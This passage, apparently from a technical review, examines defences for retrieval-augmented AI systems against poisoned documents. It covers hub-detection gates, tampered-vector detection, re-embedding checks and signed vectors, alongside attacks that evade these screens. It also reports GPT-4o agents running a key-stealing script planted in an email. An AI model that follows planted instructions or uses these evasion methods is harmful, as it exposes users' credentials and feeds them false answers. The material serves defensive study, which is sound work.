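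Pathak and Sharma conclude that the statistic cannot separate natural hubs from planted ones. The score only counts the lists a document would enter, so an honest page that answers eight common questions gets the same score as a planted page that matches eight questions.

In Pathak and Sharma's figures, however, strong attacks enter far more lists than natural hubs do. The median natural hub would enter about six lists, and 99% would enter no more than about 16, while topic-specific hubs at the chosen setting entered 368 on average. A threshold of 17 lists would admit almost every natural hub and probably still catch most of those attacks. It would miss more of the weaker hubs, some of which already score below four. An operator could automatically reject documents above the higher limit and send those between the two limits for a further check, but Pathak and Sharma did not test this.

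The gate may also quarantine documents that fill a gap in the store. Suppose 20 sentinels are about parental leave, and the store has only loosely related pages. The first actual policy on parental leave would enter all 20 lists and be quarantined. The tests would rarely reveal this problem, because most of the clean documents came from the store itself, where other documents on the same subject remained.

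### What provenance would have to decide

Pathak and Sharma propose settling ambiguous cases by checking where the document came from. When a document is retrieved for many questions, a person or a rule would have to decide whether that is appropriate for its source. A glossary from the legal department would pass, while a similar one from a new outside account would wait for a reviewer.

A provenance rule that rejects every document from an untrusted source caught all the planted hubs, but it keeps false positives to 1% only if the operator already trusts the sources of 99% of clean documents. Applying the rule only to documents that the gate has flagged would reject far fewer clean ones. If the operator trusts the sources of 80% of clean documents, the rule alone would reject 20,000 out of 100,000. The gate flags 1,200 of those 100,000, and if a document's popularity is unrelated to whether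 its source is trusted, applying the rule to the flagged documents would reject about 240.

Pathak and Sharma did not build this combination, so its recall is unknown. It would miss a hub from a trusted account, whether the attacker had stolen the account or was an employee, like Jane in the Copilot demonstration. The source record must also cover edits, or an attacker could change a page that a trusted colleague wrote.

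### Why one threshold might cover every topic

A hub aimed at one topic might, in principle, look ordinary in a count over all topics. Pathak and Sharma's hypothesis was that no such hub exists, and they tested it by building a second gate with a separate score for each topic. It calculates the share s_t(d) of topic t's sentinels whose results the document would enter, converts it to a robust z-score and takes the highest:

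z(d) = max over t of [ s_t(d) − median_t ] / max(1.4826 × MAD_t, 1/n_t)

where n_t is the number of sentinels on the topic. This gate gave no reliable improvement, and Pathak and Sharma attribute that to anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow cone of directions. According to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), Ethayarajh found in 2019 that vectors from the language models BERT and GPT-2 lie in such a cone, so that even two random sentences look similar.

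Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, describe each embedding as a vector μ that all texts share plus a part that depends on the text. They measured the length of μ for 38 encoders. For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine between two random texts is the square of μ's length. The length of μ was 0.19 for MiniLM, 0.59 for BGE-base and 0.85 for an E5 model, which gives average cosines of about 0.04, 0.35 and 0.72. Pathak and Sharma measured the average cosine between queries directly for their August paper and got 0.06, 0.36 and 0.74 for MiniLM, BGE-base and a closely related E5 model.

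A simplified example shows how the part shared by all texts links topics. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of this shared part, a part of size 0.3 common to its topic and an individual part, all perpendicular to one another. An attacker who wants to match a whole topic aims at the average embedding of its questions. The individual parts cancel out in the average, so after the average is scaled to length 1, its shared part is larger than in any ordinary text. The table compares an encoder with a large shared part (0.8) and one with a small shared part (0.2).

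| Cosine similarity | Narrow cone | Widely spread |
|---|---|---|
| Planted document to questions on its own topic | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Planted document to questions on another topic | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Typical document on that other topic to the same questions | 0.73 | 0.13 |

With the encoder whose embeddings lie in a narrow cone, the planted document ranks above typical documents even on unrelated topics. It must outrank the best documents to enter a top-ten list, so it won't appear in every list, but appearing in about four is enough for the gate to flag it. With the encoder whose embeddings are widely spread, it ranks below the typical document on other topics, so the gate might miss it.

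The evidence is mixed, and crowding can't be the whole explanation. With all five encoders, the average query on each topic pointed towards the overall average, with mean cosines from 0.47 to 0.96. Pathak and Sharma also searched for a vector that would be prominent in one topic and inconspicuous overall, and found none. But topic-level scores brought no benefit with any encoder, even MiniLM, the least crowded. The overall count should have worked best on E5-large, the most crowded, but it caught only 58% of topic-specific hubs there.

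*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* also cites later work which found that embeddings form clusters and spread more evenly within them, so a document might stand out in one cluster only. An operator can also reduce the crowding by removing the direction that the embeddings share. Ren and colleagues did this and improved text classification on 29 of 38 encoders. Nobody has tested the gate on embeddings corrected this way.

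### The disagreement with Cisco over topics

The result seems to contradict the paper on Cisco's scanner, *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), in which limiting the scan to the targeted topic raised recall from 0% to 100%.

Much of the difference comes from how the two systems decide what to flag. Cisco's had a fixed review budget, which harmless hubs had filled. The gate flags every document above its threshold, so a harmless hub cannot displace a hostile one.

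When Pathak and Sharma ran Cisco's program on their own store, the overall count caught every hub. They acknowledge that the topic-level version therefore could not do better. It also separated topic-specific hubs from clean documents only about half as widely as the overall count did.

Topic-level scores are also imprecise because each topic has few sentinels. With 5,571 sentinels and 500 topics, the average is about 11 per topic, so one extra hit moves a document's rate by nine percentage points. On MiniLM, the topic-level gate flagged 33% of overview passages. It caught 85% of the text hubs on average, compared with 91% for the single threshold.

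Topic-level scores raised recall in two of five repeat runs with vector hubs, by up to 6.5 percentage points in one and up to 2.5 in the other, so the claim that they add nothing is slightly too strong.

Small, isolated topics are the clearest exception. Among the COVID-19 documents, an effective hub could evade both gates. Pathak and Sharma attribute this to geometry, because an isolated subject shares less of its direction with the rest. A shortage of sentinels may matter just as much. These documents made up about a third of the store, but only 50 of the 10,200 queries concerned them, and about half of those became sentinels. A hub that appeared in the results for three of these roughly 25 sentinels would reach 12% of them but still have fewer than four hits, unless it also matched some cluster centres.

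Topic-level scores did worse than the overall count there, because legitimate documents on the subject are also close together and score highly within it. Adding sentinels seems more promising. The rank correlation between the gate's score and a count over all the queries was 0.77 with the original set, 0.92 with 8,000 sentinels and 0.98 with every query. The operator would need real or realistic questions on the subject, which may be hard to collect if few people have asked any.

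### When users start asking about something new

Sentinels also become outdated. Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, studied a gate that adds sentinels from live questions. Suppose a company launches a product and somebody uploads a page that matches most questions about it. No sentinel concerns the product yet, so the gate admits the page. After m questions, a monitor notices the new subject and starts to turn further questions into sentinels. The gate can remove the page only when the page has enough hits, and by then the store has returned it for at least this many questions:

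E = m + (T − c) / r, with the fraction rounded up

T is the number of hits at which the gate acts, c is the number the page had at the start, and r is the number that each new question adds. With m = 5, T = 14, c = 0 and r = 1, the page reaches 19 questions. Faster computers don't reduce this number, because the gate depends on users asking questions. The formula assumes that each question that supplies a new sentinel also retrieves the page, which is usually true while few other documents cover the subject. As legitimate documents are added, they push the page out of the results anyway.

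Pathak tested the formula on records of what Wikipedia readers viewed before and during the first months of COVID-19. Five new subjects appeared for which a hub would have been 2 to 11 hits short, and the exposure matched the formula for each. No such subject appeared in six consecutive months of 2023, so ordinary month-to-month changes may not matter much. An operator who knows a product is about to launch can also write sentinels in advance, which Pathak's calculation deliberately leaves out.

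New sentinels help only if the gate retests old documents, so an admission check still needs periodic rescans. In pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL, counting hits on 5,000 sentinels increased insertion time by only 0.33%.

If the gate counts hits by searching an approximate index that misses many true neighbours, it also misses many of the hub's hits. In one test on 8.8 million passages, the index found only about a quarter of the true neighbours, and the gate never removed the hub. The hub was also less of a threat with this index, which returned it for only two questions, compared with 35 for an exact search. But it would remain in the store and could do more harm after an upgrade to a better index. Pathak avoids the problem by comparing documents with the sentinels exactly, while users' searches still use the approximate index.

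### Safeguards against slow mass insertion

An attacker can also try to raise the gate's threshold. Suppose the operator recalculates the threshold from the latest 5,000 submissions so that it flags no more than 50 of them. If 51 of them are planted documents that would each enter 12 lists, the new threshold has to be higher than 12, even if the gate quarantined all 51. A later hub with 12 hits would then pass.

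Pathak and Sharma propose three safeguards:

- The threshold comes from an external set of clean documents that the operator updates slowly, so a wave of submissions can't shift it.
- A velocity monitor looks for many documents that each score below the threshold but gather in the same region of the embedding space.
- A periodic scan of the whole index looks for hubs that match questions outside the sentinel set.

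The June study reports no tests of the external baseline or the velocity monitor, and it excludes coordinated attacks. A velocity monitor, like the batch tests, would probably have trouble detecting an attacker who spreads the documents over months.

Large stores often divide their documents between several machines, called shards. In their August paper, Pathak and Sharma showed that a test for groups fails if it is run separately on each shard's arrivals and the attacker's documents land on different shards. The monitor has to cover the arrivals on all shards together.

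### Documents aimed at one question

The main gap is that the June study excludes attacks on a single question, such as PoisonedRAG's passages and Jane's file. Such a document gets hits only on sentinels that happen to be close to its question.

The August paper measured the gap with documents whose embedding was identical to the target question's. The gate admitted 50.6% of these documents on average, but the rate was 60.9% for those aimed at questions far from the average query and 38.4% for those aimed at questions close to it, where there are more sentinels nearby. On the store of general web documents, it admitted 89.9%. The rate also depends heavily on the encoder. In a separate comparison, the gate admitted only 9% on E5-large but between 61% and 78% on four other encoders. Even on E5-large, groups of ten documents got past the gate and the group tests, and took an average of 9.3 of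 the top ten places.

Pathak and Sharma also tested ordinary text. For each target question, they added ten documents that combined the question's words with a false claim, much like the simpler version of PoisonedRAG. All ten passed the gate and filled the top ten results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, repeated the false claim for 88% of the targets, and for none of them without the planted documents. This result is for the gate that examines documents one at a time, and a test for near-duplicates might well have caught ten texts so similar to one another.

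An alternative is a monitor that runs after retrieval and flags a question if recent documents dominate its results and hardly any other question retrieves those documents. In a test on 300 attacks and 300 honest uploads, it caught every attack with a 1% false-positive rate.

The monitor did far better than Pathak and Sharma's best trained classifier, which caught 4.2% at admission, but the honest uploads in the comparison were on subjects that many users asked about. A new page that only one employee needs would look much like an attack. Pathak and Sharma also list ways around the monitor, such as waiting until the planted documents are no longer recent or sending artificial questions to create demand. The monitor has to observe some questions before it can estimate demand, so the first users to ask may receive the false answer unless the system delays new documents.

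## Vectors altered after embedding

All the screens above rely on a document's stored vector being the one the encoder produced from its text. Someone with write access to the store can replace that vector. Suppose a company keeps both its old and its current travel rules, and an attacker changes the vector of the old passage so that it ranks first for questions about hotel prices. The assistant then gives an outdated price limit. The stored text is all genuine, so a text filter or a human reviewer finds nothing wrong, and a check at admission doesn't help if the vector is changed later.

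In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) tested whether anomaly detectors notice altered vectors, though the attack in the study is meant to steal data rather than poison the index. An insider adds documents to the store, hides data in their vectors and later recovers it from a backup, which tools that scan documents for leaks do not inspect. The altered vectors still have to work in search, so the study also shows how far a vector can move before a detector reacts.

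### What the detectors caught

Wanger trained two standard detectors on 27 clean vectors made with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large encoder. One was an isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits separate from the rest. The other was a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the clean data. Wanger then used both to score 41 other vectors before and after altering them.

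| Alteration | Cosine with the original | AUROC, isolation forest | AUROC, one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotation | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Scaling by 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Weak noise | 0.964 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Medium noise | 0.874 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Strong noise | 0.336 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same offset added to every vector | 0.527 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The detectors did not reliably catch scaling or weak noise, although Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* reports that they reliably catch noise, scaling and offsets, and the paper's conclusion is similar. Both detectors rated the scaled vectors as more normal than the clean ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, the isolation forest flagged only about 10% of the vectors with weak noise.

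A length check would probably have caught the scaled vectors. The cosines in the table match what noise of these strengths would produce on vectors of length 1, so the clean vectors evidently all had length 1 and the scaled ones did not. Medium noise would also have lengthened the vectors, to about 1.14, but an attacker can restore the length after adding noise.

Wanger repeated the test on four open encoders with the same 68 passages. Three gave similar results. On the fourth, made by Nomic, the detectors found neither noise nor offsets, but these had barely changed the vectors. The same noise lowered the cosine similarity between original and altered vectors to 0.964 on another encoder with the same number of dimensions, but left it at 1.000 on Nomic's. Nomic's vectors must therefore have been at least about nine times as long.

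The larger test, on 16,763 medical passages and 10,002 from the question site Quora, used only the Nomic encoder. The detectors again performed at chance on noise, offsets and small rotations, but this mostly shows that they miss changes too small to matter.

The alterations also did little harm to search. With 204 paraphrased questions, the correct passage came first 82.8% of the time both in the clean store and after a small rotation or scaling. Medium noise lowered this to 80.4%, or five fewer questions, which an operator monitoring search quality would hardly notice.

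### Why small rotations go unnoticed

A rotation is a matrix R for which RᵀR = I. For any two vectors x and y,

(Rx) · (Ry) = xᵀRᵀRy = x · y

Rotating a batch of vectors doesn't change the dot product of any two of them, so their lengths and the angles and distances between them stay the same too. A test that uses only the vectors in the batch, such as one that measures the average distance to the nearest neighbour within it, therefore gives the same result before and after the whole batch is rotated.

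But Wanger's detectors compared altered vectors with clean ones, and a rotation does change those distances. In the long thin cloud from the first section, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2, a point 2 units from the mean along the wide axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 1. Rotating it by 1° about the mean raises the distance only to about 1.01, while rotating it by 90° puts it on the narrow axis and raises the distance to 10. In a perfectly round cloud, rotating the point about the mean would not change its distance.

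The results fit this explanation. The detectors detected the larger rotations of real embeddings, but they performed near chance on random vectors spread evenly in all directions, no matter how far Wanger rotated those vectors.

| Encoder and collection | Cosine with the original | AUROC, one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large, 68 passages | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| text-embedding-3-large, 68 passages | 0.84 | 0.92 |
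| text-embedding-3-large, 68 passages | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Nomic, 16,763 medical passages | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Nomic, 16,763 medical passages | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Nomic, 16,763 medical passages | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The detectors therefore missed only small rotations. Hiding 1,920 bytes per vector, the figure Help Net Security gives, requires a rotation that leaves the vector about perpendicular to the original. This ruins search, and the SVM detected it perfectly on real embeddings. Wanger estimates that an attacker could hide about 290 bytes while keeping the cosine above 0.7, but the SVM's AUROC was already between 0.86 and 0.92 with 256 bytes.

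An attacker who knew the detectors was much better at evading them. In a test on vectors of 128 numbers, Wanger allowed each vector to move by up to 0.5. The SVM detected random noise of that size with an AUROC of 1.00. When the attack searched for changes that the SVM would classify as normal, the AUROC fell to zero for both detectors, meaning every altered vector was scored as more normal than every clean one. The altered vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals.

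Checking or rescaling vector lengths may stop this evasion. A vector of length 1 that moves by 0.5 and keeps a cosine of 0.999 with the original has changed almost entirely in length. If the attack used most of the movement it was allowed, a length check would expose it, and a store that scales every vector to length 1 would undo it. Wanger tested neither defense, nor whether the evading vectors could carry hidden data. An attacker who also had to keep the length fixed might still evade the detectors, though probably with smaller changes.

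### Re-embedding the stored text

A more direct check is to run the stored text through the encoder again and compare the result with the stored vector. *TriShieldRAG* did this before its experiments to look for an off-by-one error in joining files of vectors, rather than for attacks. Such an error pairs vectors with the wrong passages, so the store returns fluent but wrong results without reporting an error. The new and stored vectors had a cosine similarity of 1.0000 at the seven positions checked in each of three collections.

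Unaltered vectors can also fail the check. The stored vectors came from the passage text alone, and when the check included the titles, the cosine on longer passages fell to between 0.43 and 0.68. An operator who had forgotten how the store was built could easily mistake this for tampering. A new encoder version or a different length limit could have a similar effect. Failures across most passages of a certain kind suggest a changed setting, since an attacker may need to alter only a few passages.

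Seven spot checks can reveal a systematic fault but not a targeted attack. An operator would have to check a random 45% of the store to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of five altered vectors among 2.68 million. Checking every vector is feasible, since it would take about 45 minutes at the roughly 1,000 passages per second that *TriShieldRAG* reports for one workstation.

### How much difference to tolerate

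Recomputed vectors don't always match the stored ones exactly, because rounding depends on the order in which a processor adds numbers. Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, found that a single pipeline can be made perfectly reproducible but that changing the numerical precision shifts the embeddings. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, found that common set-ups do not reproduce vectors exactly across batch sizes or processor types. An operator may therefore accept any stored vector whose cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least a threshold τ.

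An attacker can move a vector anywhere within that limit. Suppose a question is 30° from the right passage and 32° from the next one, a margin of 2°. A limit of τ = 0.999 allows a vector to turn by up to 2.56°. The attacker can turn the second passage's vector to about 29.4° from the question, which puts it first, and the altered vector still passes the check. In general, a question q is exposed if

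θ_next(q) − θ_right(q) < arccos τ

where the two angles are those from the question to the nearest wrong passage and to the right one. An operator can calculate the share of exposed questions from clean vectors and a log of past questions, without attacking anything. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did so on five collections with two encoders.

| What the check has to tolerate | Questions exposed |
|---|---|
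| Rounding differences only | Up to 5.5% |
| An encoder running at 8-bit instead of full precision | 98–100% |
| A store that keeps 8 bits per number | 2–15% |
| A store that keeps 4 bits per number | 55–89% |
| A store that uses product quantisation | About 100% |
| A store that keeps 1 bit per number | 100% |

Product quantisation cuts each vector into sections and stores only the ID of the closest codebook entry for each section. The angle between an unaltered vector and its stored form can then be tens of degrees, so a check that allows for this error has to accept almost any vector.

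These figures overstate the practical danger somewhat. They cover only questions for which the right passage originally ranked first, and they assume that the attacker knows the question. Some of the passages that could outrank the right one are near-copies of it. Without exact duplicates, the 5.5% in the first row falls to at most 1.2%.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also carried out the attack on a store of 57,638 documents with product quantisation. Every altered vector passed the check, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the target questions. In another test, on a Raspberry Pi 5 with a small language model, they used the 8-bit tolerance and added an editorial note that would pass a content review. The note was retrieved only because its vector had been altered, and correct answers fell from 75% to 39%.

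In the proposed remedy for compressed stores, the operator computes codes from the text and compares them with the stored codes. A neighbouring code is allowed only where the operator's own value is close to a boundary. The operator then overwrites the stored codes with the computed ones. This method accepted every unaltered vector in the samples tested on three platforms and blocked all the altered ones in the product-quantisation attack.

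On an ordinary server, an operator who has just re-embedded a passage can keep the new vector and discard the old one, so an attacker cannot exploit the comparison's tolerance. Comparing the two vectors is then useful mainly as evidence that somebody tampered with the store. Re-embedding is harder on small devices. Embedding 950 passages on the Raspberry Pi's processor took about 29 minutes, which is why publishers often supply ready-made vectors with the text.

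### Signing vectors

A digital signature needs no tolerance, because it tests whether the stored data has changed at all since it was signed. Wanger proposes a scheme called VectorPin, which hashes the text and the vector when the encoder produces the vector. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. VectorPin then signs both hashes and the encoder's name with a private key. According to its documentation, the signature ties the vector to its text, model and producer. Anyone with the public key can check the signature later, and the check fails if the vector has been rotated even slightly.

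SFO Museum signs the embeddings it publishes because nobody can spot-check a vector by eye, and accidental or malicious changes may be imperceptible (Cope, 2026, *Asserting claims*).

Signatures that require an exact match fail when a store alters the vectors. Wanger put 500 synthetic vectors through seven store configurations. Two used product quantisation and returned clean vectors with average cosines of 0.76 and 0.88 to the originals, so every signature on them would fail. The other five returned vectors with a cosine of 1.0000, but that doesn't guarantee identical bytes. Rescaling vectors to length 1, for example, would break the signature without changing the cosine. Operators of stores that alter vectors would need to keep the originals elsewhere.

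Re-embedding and signing find different problems:

| What happened | Re-embedding | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker altered a vector after signing | Found, if the change exceeds the tolerance | Found |
| An insider signed a vector that does not match its text | Found, if the mismatch exceeds the tolerance | Missed |
| An attacker replaced a passage and its vector with a new matching pair | Missed | Found |
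| An attacker restored an old passage with its original vector and signature | Missed | Missed |
| An author submitted false text, and the system embedded and signed it | Missed | Missed |

Jane's file in the Copilot demonstration belongs in the last row. Its vector would match its text, and a signature on it would be valid, because neither check tests whether the text is true.

The fourth row could bring back last year's hotel limit. VectorPin records the time of signing but does not require anyone to check it, so the operator would also need a trusted list of current documents. Optional fields can tie a signature to a particular record, which stops an attacker from copying a signed passage into another record. The operator has to treat a missing signature as a failure, or an attacker could delete the signature to avoid the check.

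### Controls built into vector stores

Wanger surveyed the documentation of seven products (Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS) and reported in May 2026 that none had a built-in check of vector integrity, anomaly detection for new vectors or signed provenance. The survey excludes checks that operators add themselves, such as Cisco's hub scanner. Wanger has an interest in the result, since the paper presents VectorPin as something a database vendor could adopt or acquire.

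OWASP recommends regular audits of a knowledge base's integrity, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that it does not specify how to tie stored vectors to their text. Operators therefore have to choose a method and a tolerance.

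## Documents written to look typical

A false passage can have a genuine vector, and if it reads like other documents on its subject, that vector will probably look ordinary too. This limits what any test of vectors can detect. Three attack papers from 2026 give some idea of how close attackers have come to that limit.

### Honest and false answers in the same place

A new passage enters the top k results for a question q when its similarity to q exceeds τ_q, the similarity of the passage now in k-th place. An attacker who wants to mislead people asking this one question only needs a similarity slightly above τ_q. Honest answers have similarities in that range too, and most of the passages ranked above k-th place are honest.

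If two passages differ only in the hotel limit they give, their vectors are nearly identical, so a screen that examines only the vectors will almost certainly admit both or reject both.

The limit can also be put in terms of error rates. Suppose a screen flags every vector in some region R. Its recall is P(R), the share of poisoned documents in that region, and its false-positive rate is C(R), the share of clean ones. Then

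recall − false-positive rate = P(R) − C(R) ≤ TV(P, C)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference, over all regions of the embedding space, between the share of poisoned vectors and the share of clean vectors in a region. It is 1 if poisoned and clean vectors never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. At a TV of 0.1, a screen with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 11% of poisoned documents, whatever formula it uses. At 0, a screen does no better than flagging documents at random.

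Position and content are separate properties, and the vector mostly reveals the position:

| Position of the vector | Honest content | False or hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | A hospital's FAQ page; a company's first policy on parental leave | A passage that starts with a copied question; a hub |
| Ordinary | Most documents | The travel policy with the hotel price changed |

An outlier score helps an operator tell the rows apart, but users need protection from the documents in the right-hand column.

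### An example with five results

Suppose the question "How much may a hotel cost?" has the embedding (1, 0, 0), and the store returns five passages. The fifth has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the question. This is a realistic score to beat: *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues) reports the same average for the fifth clean result on MS MARCO, among questions where the attack succeeded.

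The centre of the company's travel documents is at (0.6, 0.8, 0). The screen flags any passage whose centroid score (1 minus its cosine similarity to that centre) is above 0.15.

| Passage | Embedding | Cosine with the question | Outlier score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best honest passage | (0.85, 0.45, 0.27) | 0.85 | 0.13 | Admitted, ranks first |
| Fifth honest passage | (0.75, 0.60, 0.28) | 0.75 | 0.07 | Admitted, drops to sixth |
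| False passage with a copied question | (0.95, 0.20, 0.24) | 0.95 | 0.27 | Flagged |
| False passage in ordinary prose | (0.76, 0.62, 0.19) | 0.76 | 0.05 | Admitted, ranks fifth |

The copied question gives the third passage a much higher similarity than retrieval requires, and the screen flags it. The fourth passage is barely similar enough to be retrieved and has the lowest outlier score in the table. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag both legitimate passages.

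An operator could instead quarantine every new passage that would enter the top five for this question. That rule would catch the false passage, but also every legitimate passage that could have improved the answer. It may still be worth using for a few sensitive questions, such as those about bank details, if few new documents concern them.

### What remains detectable

The argument applies to a single document that an attacker aims at one question and carefully makes look ordinary. A document aimed at many questions has to rank high enough to be retrieved for all of them, which is what Pathak and Sharma's gate detects. Attackers who don't know about a screen, or don't try to evade it, still leave copied questions and gibberish in their documents.

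Sets of documents are a more complicated case. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, prove that documents aimed at one question can spread out only so far. For a set of embeddings with centre c,

average squared distance to the question = average squared distance to c + squared distance from c to the question

The documents therefore can't be further from their own centre, on this measure, than they are from the question. With embeddings of length 1, a slightly stronger bound follows. If n documents each have a cosine of s with the question, their average cosine with one another is at least

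(n s² − 1) / (n − 1)

For five documents with s = 0.95, a plausible value for documents that copy the question, the bound is 0.88, so their average distance is at most 0.49. For five with s = 0.75, the bound is 0.45, which allows an average distance of up to 1.05. Clean passages in the GuardRAG measurements were 0.65 to 0.68 apart. Documents that copy the question therefore have to form a tight group, but the geometry allows documents that barely meet the threshold to be more scattered than clean ones. They may still resemble each other because they all support the same false answer.

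The argument also assumes that attackers can find text with a suitable vector. They can often do this by slightly changing a legitimate passage, but a malicious instruction needs accompanying text to make it relevant.

### Any text, with access to the encoder alone

Chang and colleagues at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (not the Cisco team) tested how hard that is. Their attacker knows the question and can send texts to the encoder's public interface, but can't see the encoder's weights or read the store. For each question, the attacker adds one item containing hostile text and a short string that causes the item to be retrieved.

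The tests used 100 questions from each of 11 collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. Without an added string, the hostile text never reached the top five results. On seven collections, adding a string of five to ten tokens was enough for near-perfect retrieval. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, the retrieval rate typically exceeded 80% with about 15 tokens. One string cost $0.21 to produce with an OpenAI encoder.

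The paper's summary claims near-100% retrieval on 11 benchmarks and eight encoders, but the tests did not cover all 88 combinations. One encoder was tested on all 11 benchmarks, and the other seven were compared on FiQA, a financial benchmark of about 58,000 documents. On FiQA, the attack put a poisoned document in the top five results for 100% of the questions with seven encoders and 90% with OpenAI's.

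The attack's success depended on the similarity of the fifth clean result (τ_q in the example above). The size of the collection made no visible difference. That similarity averaged about 0.64 on NFCorpus, a medical collection where the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it was as high as 0.82 for questions where the attack failed. Good existing answers therefore offer some protection, as they did in the MINJA tests.

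These results show that an attacker can bring almost any text close to a question. In one test, a string raised the cosine similarity from about −0.1 to as much as 0.76. The resulting vectors may still look abnormal, so an embedding screen might catch some of these items. The attack was designed to maximize similarity, and the tests included no outlier score, hybrid search or reranking.

The three defences in the study gave little protection. Rephrasing the question lowered retrieval of the poisoned items by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and did not lower it at all when the attacker anticipated the rephrasing. Hiding random tokens from the encoder had a negligible effect. The third defence checked perplexity, which was higher for the poisoned items than for clean text, but an adaptive version of the items had lower perplexity than clean text and still worked.

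In a further test, the hostile item was an email in a user's mailbox with instructions to run a script that copied private login keys. A team of agents based on GPT-4o ran the script in 80% of trials when the email also contained the user's question, and in 72% with the string alone. A single GPT-4o agent with the same tools ran it in only 2 to 4%. The retrieval rate was 100% in all these tests, so the difference arose after retrieval.

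### One fluent document per question

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) comes closer to testing the limit because its attack is designed to produce fluent, relevant text. The attacker has a copy of the encoder, knows the question and adds one document for it. With Contriever as the encoder, that document reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions on a 361,000-passage version of Natural Questions and 81.3% on MS MARCO. Llama-2-7B-Chat then gave the attacker's answer to 57.5% of the questions on Natural Questions and 54.8% on MS MARCO.

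When Qian moved the same documents to stores with five other encoders, the rate fell to between 57% and 73%. It also fell as the collection grew, from 86.4% with 100,000 passages to 74.2% with 21 million. Documents that were relevant but not optimised reached the top ten for only 38.2% of questions.

Qian ran four detectors on the documents and on three older attacks, re-implemented with one document per question:

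| Detector | Zhong and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| A simplified RAGuard | 67.8% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 34.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |

The last row is hard to interpret because the paper gives no false-positive rates. If the Mahalanobis screen flagged 5% of clean documents, its 31.6% detection rate would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.80 under the rough conversion used earlier. If it flagged 30% of clean documents, it would barely distinguish them from poisoned ones.

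The perplexity result is clearer because 95% of clean Natural Questions passages had a perplexity below 48.6, so a threshold of 50 would flag slightly under 5% of them. The 8.7% detection rate for attack documents is not much higher. Mean perplexity was 32.4 for attack documents and 28.4 for clean ones, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

Human readers did little better at spotting SilentRetrieval documents. Ten annotators with research experience in language processing rated 150 documents of each kind and flagged 14.7% of the SilentRetrieval documents and 7.3% of the clean ones. The difference isn't statistically significant, though a larger sample might well confirm it. They flagged 56.7% of the PoisonedRAG documents and 83.3% of those made with the method of Zhong and colleagues. Human review of suspicious documents is therefore a weak safeguard unless the reviewer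 checks the facts or the source.

### Defences on both sides of the model

Qian got better results from defences that run once the question is known. A reranker reads the question together with each candidate passage, then reorders the candidates. Passage isolation has the model answer from each passage separately and takes the most common answer.

| Defence | In the top five | Attacker's answer given | Added time |
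|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 57.5% | – |
| Hybrid search | 68.1% | 52.3% | Not given |
| Reranker | 62.4% | 46.8% | 120 ms |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 54.7% | 41.5% | 120 ms |
| Isolation, five passages | 76.8% | 38.2% | 5 times the original |
| All three, five passages | 54.7% | 25.6% | 6 times the original |
| All three, ten passages | 54.7% | 21.3% | 11 times the original |

Dividing the second figure by the first shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer when the document reached the top five. This was about 75% with no defence and about 76% with hybrid search and the reranker, so these two kept documents out but did not make the model less likely to repeat the attacker's answer when one got through. Isolation left retrieval unchanged and cut the ratio to about 50%.

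One poisoned passage among five won the vote surprisingly often, presumably because the unpoisoned passages frequently gave no answer or disagreed. The same problem should affect ordinary questions when only one passage contains the answer, since the other four can outvote it. Qian reports the extra time required but not how many ordinary questions the system still answered correctly.

An attacker who anticipated the reranker raised the share of documents in the top ten from 73.2% to 79.4%, or from 67.3% to 71.6% when hybrid search was also used. Qian did not test an adaptive attack against all three defences together, so the 25.6% and 21.3% figures are probably optimistic. Without defences, adding three documents per question instead of one raised the attack's success rate to 69.2%, and three agreeing passages would be harder to outvote.

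Adding layers helps only if they check different things. The false hotel passage in the example has a centroid score of 0.05, lower than that of either honest passage, so in a design such as TriShieldRAG the other two layers would have to catch it.

### Ten documents without the question

Jung and colleagues designed CamoDocs to avoid two signs of PoisonedRAG, the copied question and the tight group. Their attacker cannot access the store's encoder or the answering model, and instead optimises against a different encoder. The attacker adds ten documents per question, and these made up 0.011 to 0.037% of the three main collections.

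They tested the attack against seven defences that all run after retrieval. The table gives attack success with Contriever, five retrieved passages and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | CamoDocs: HotpotQA | CamoDocs: Natural Questions | CamoDocs: MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG: HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG: Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG: MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
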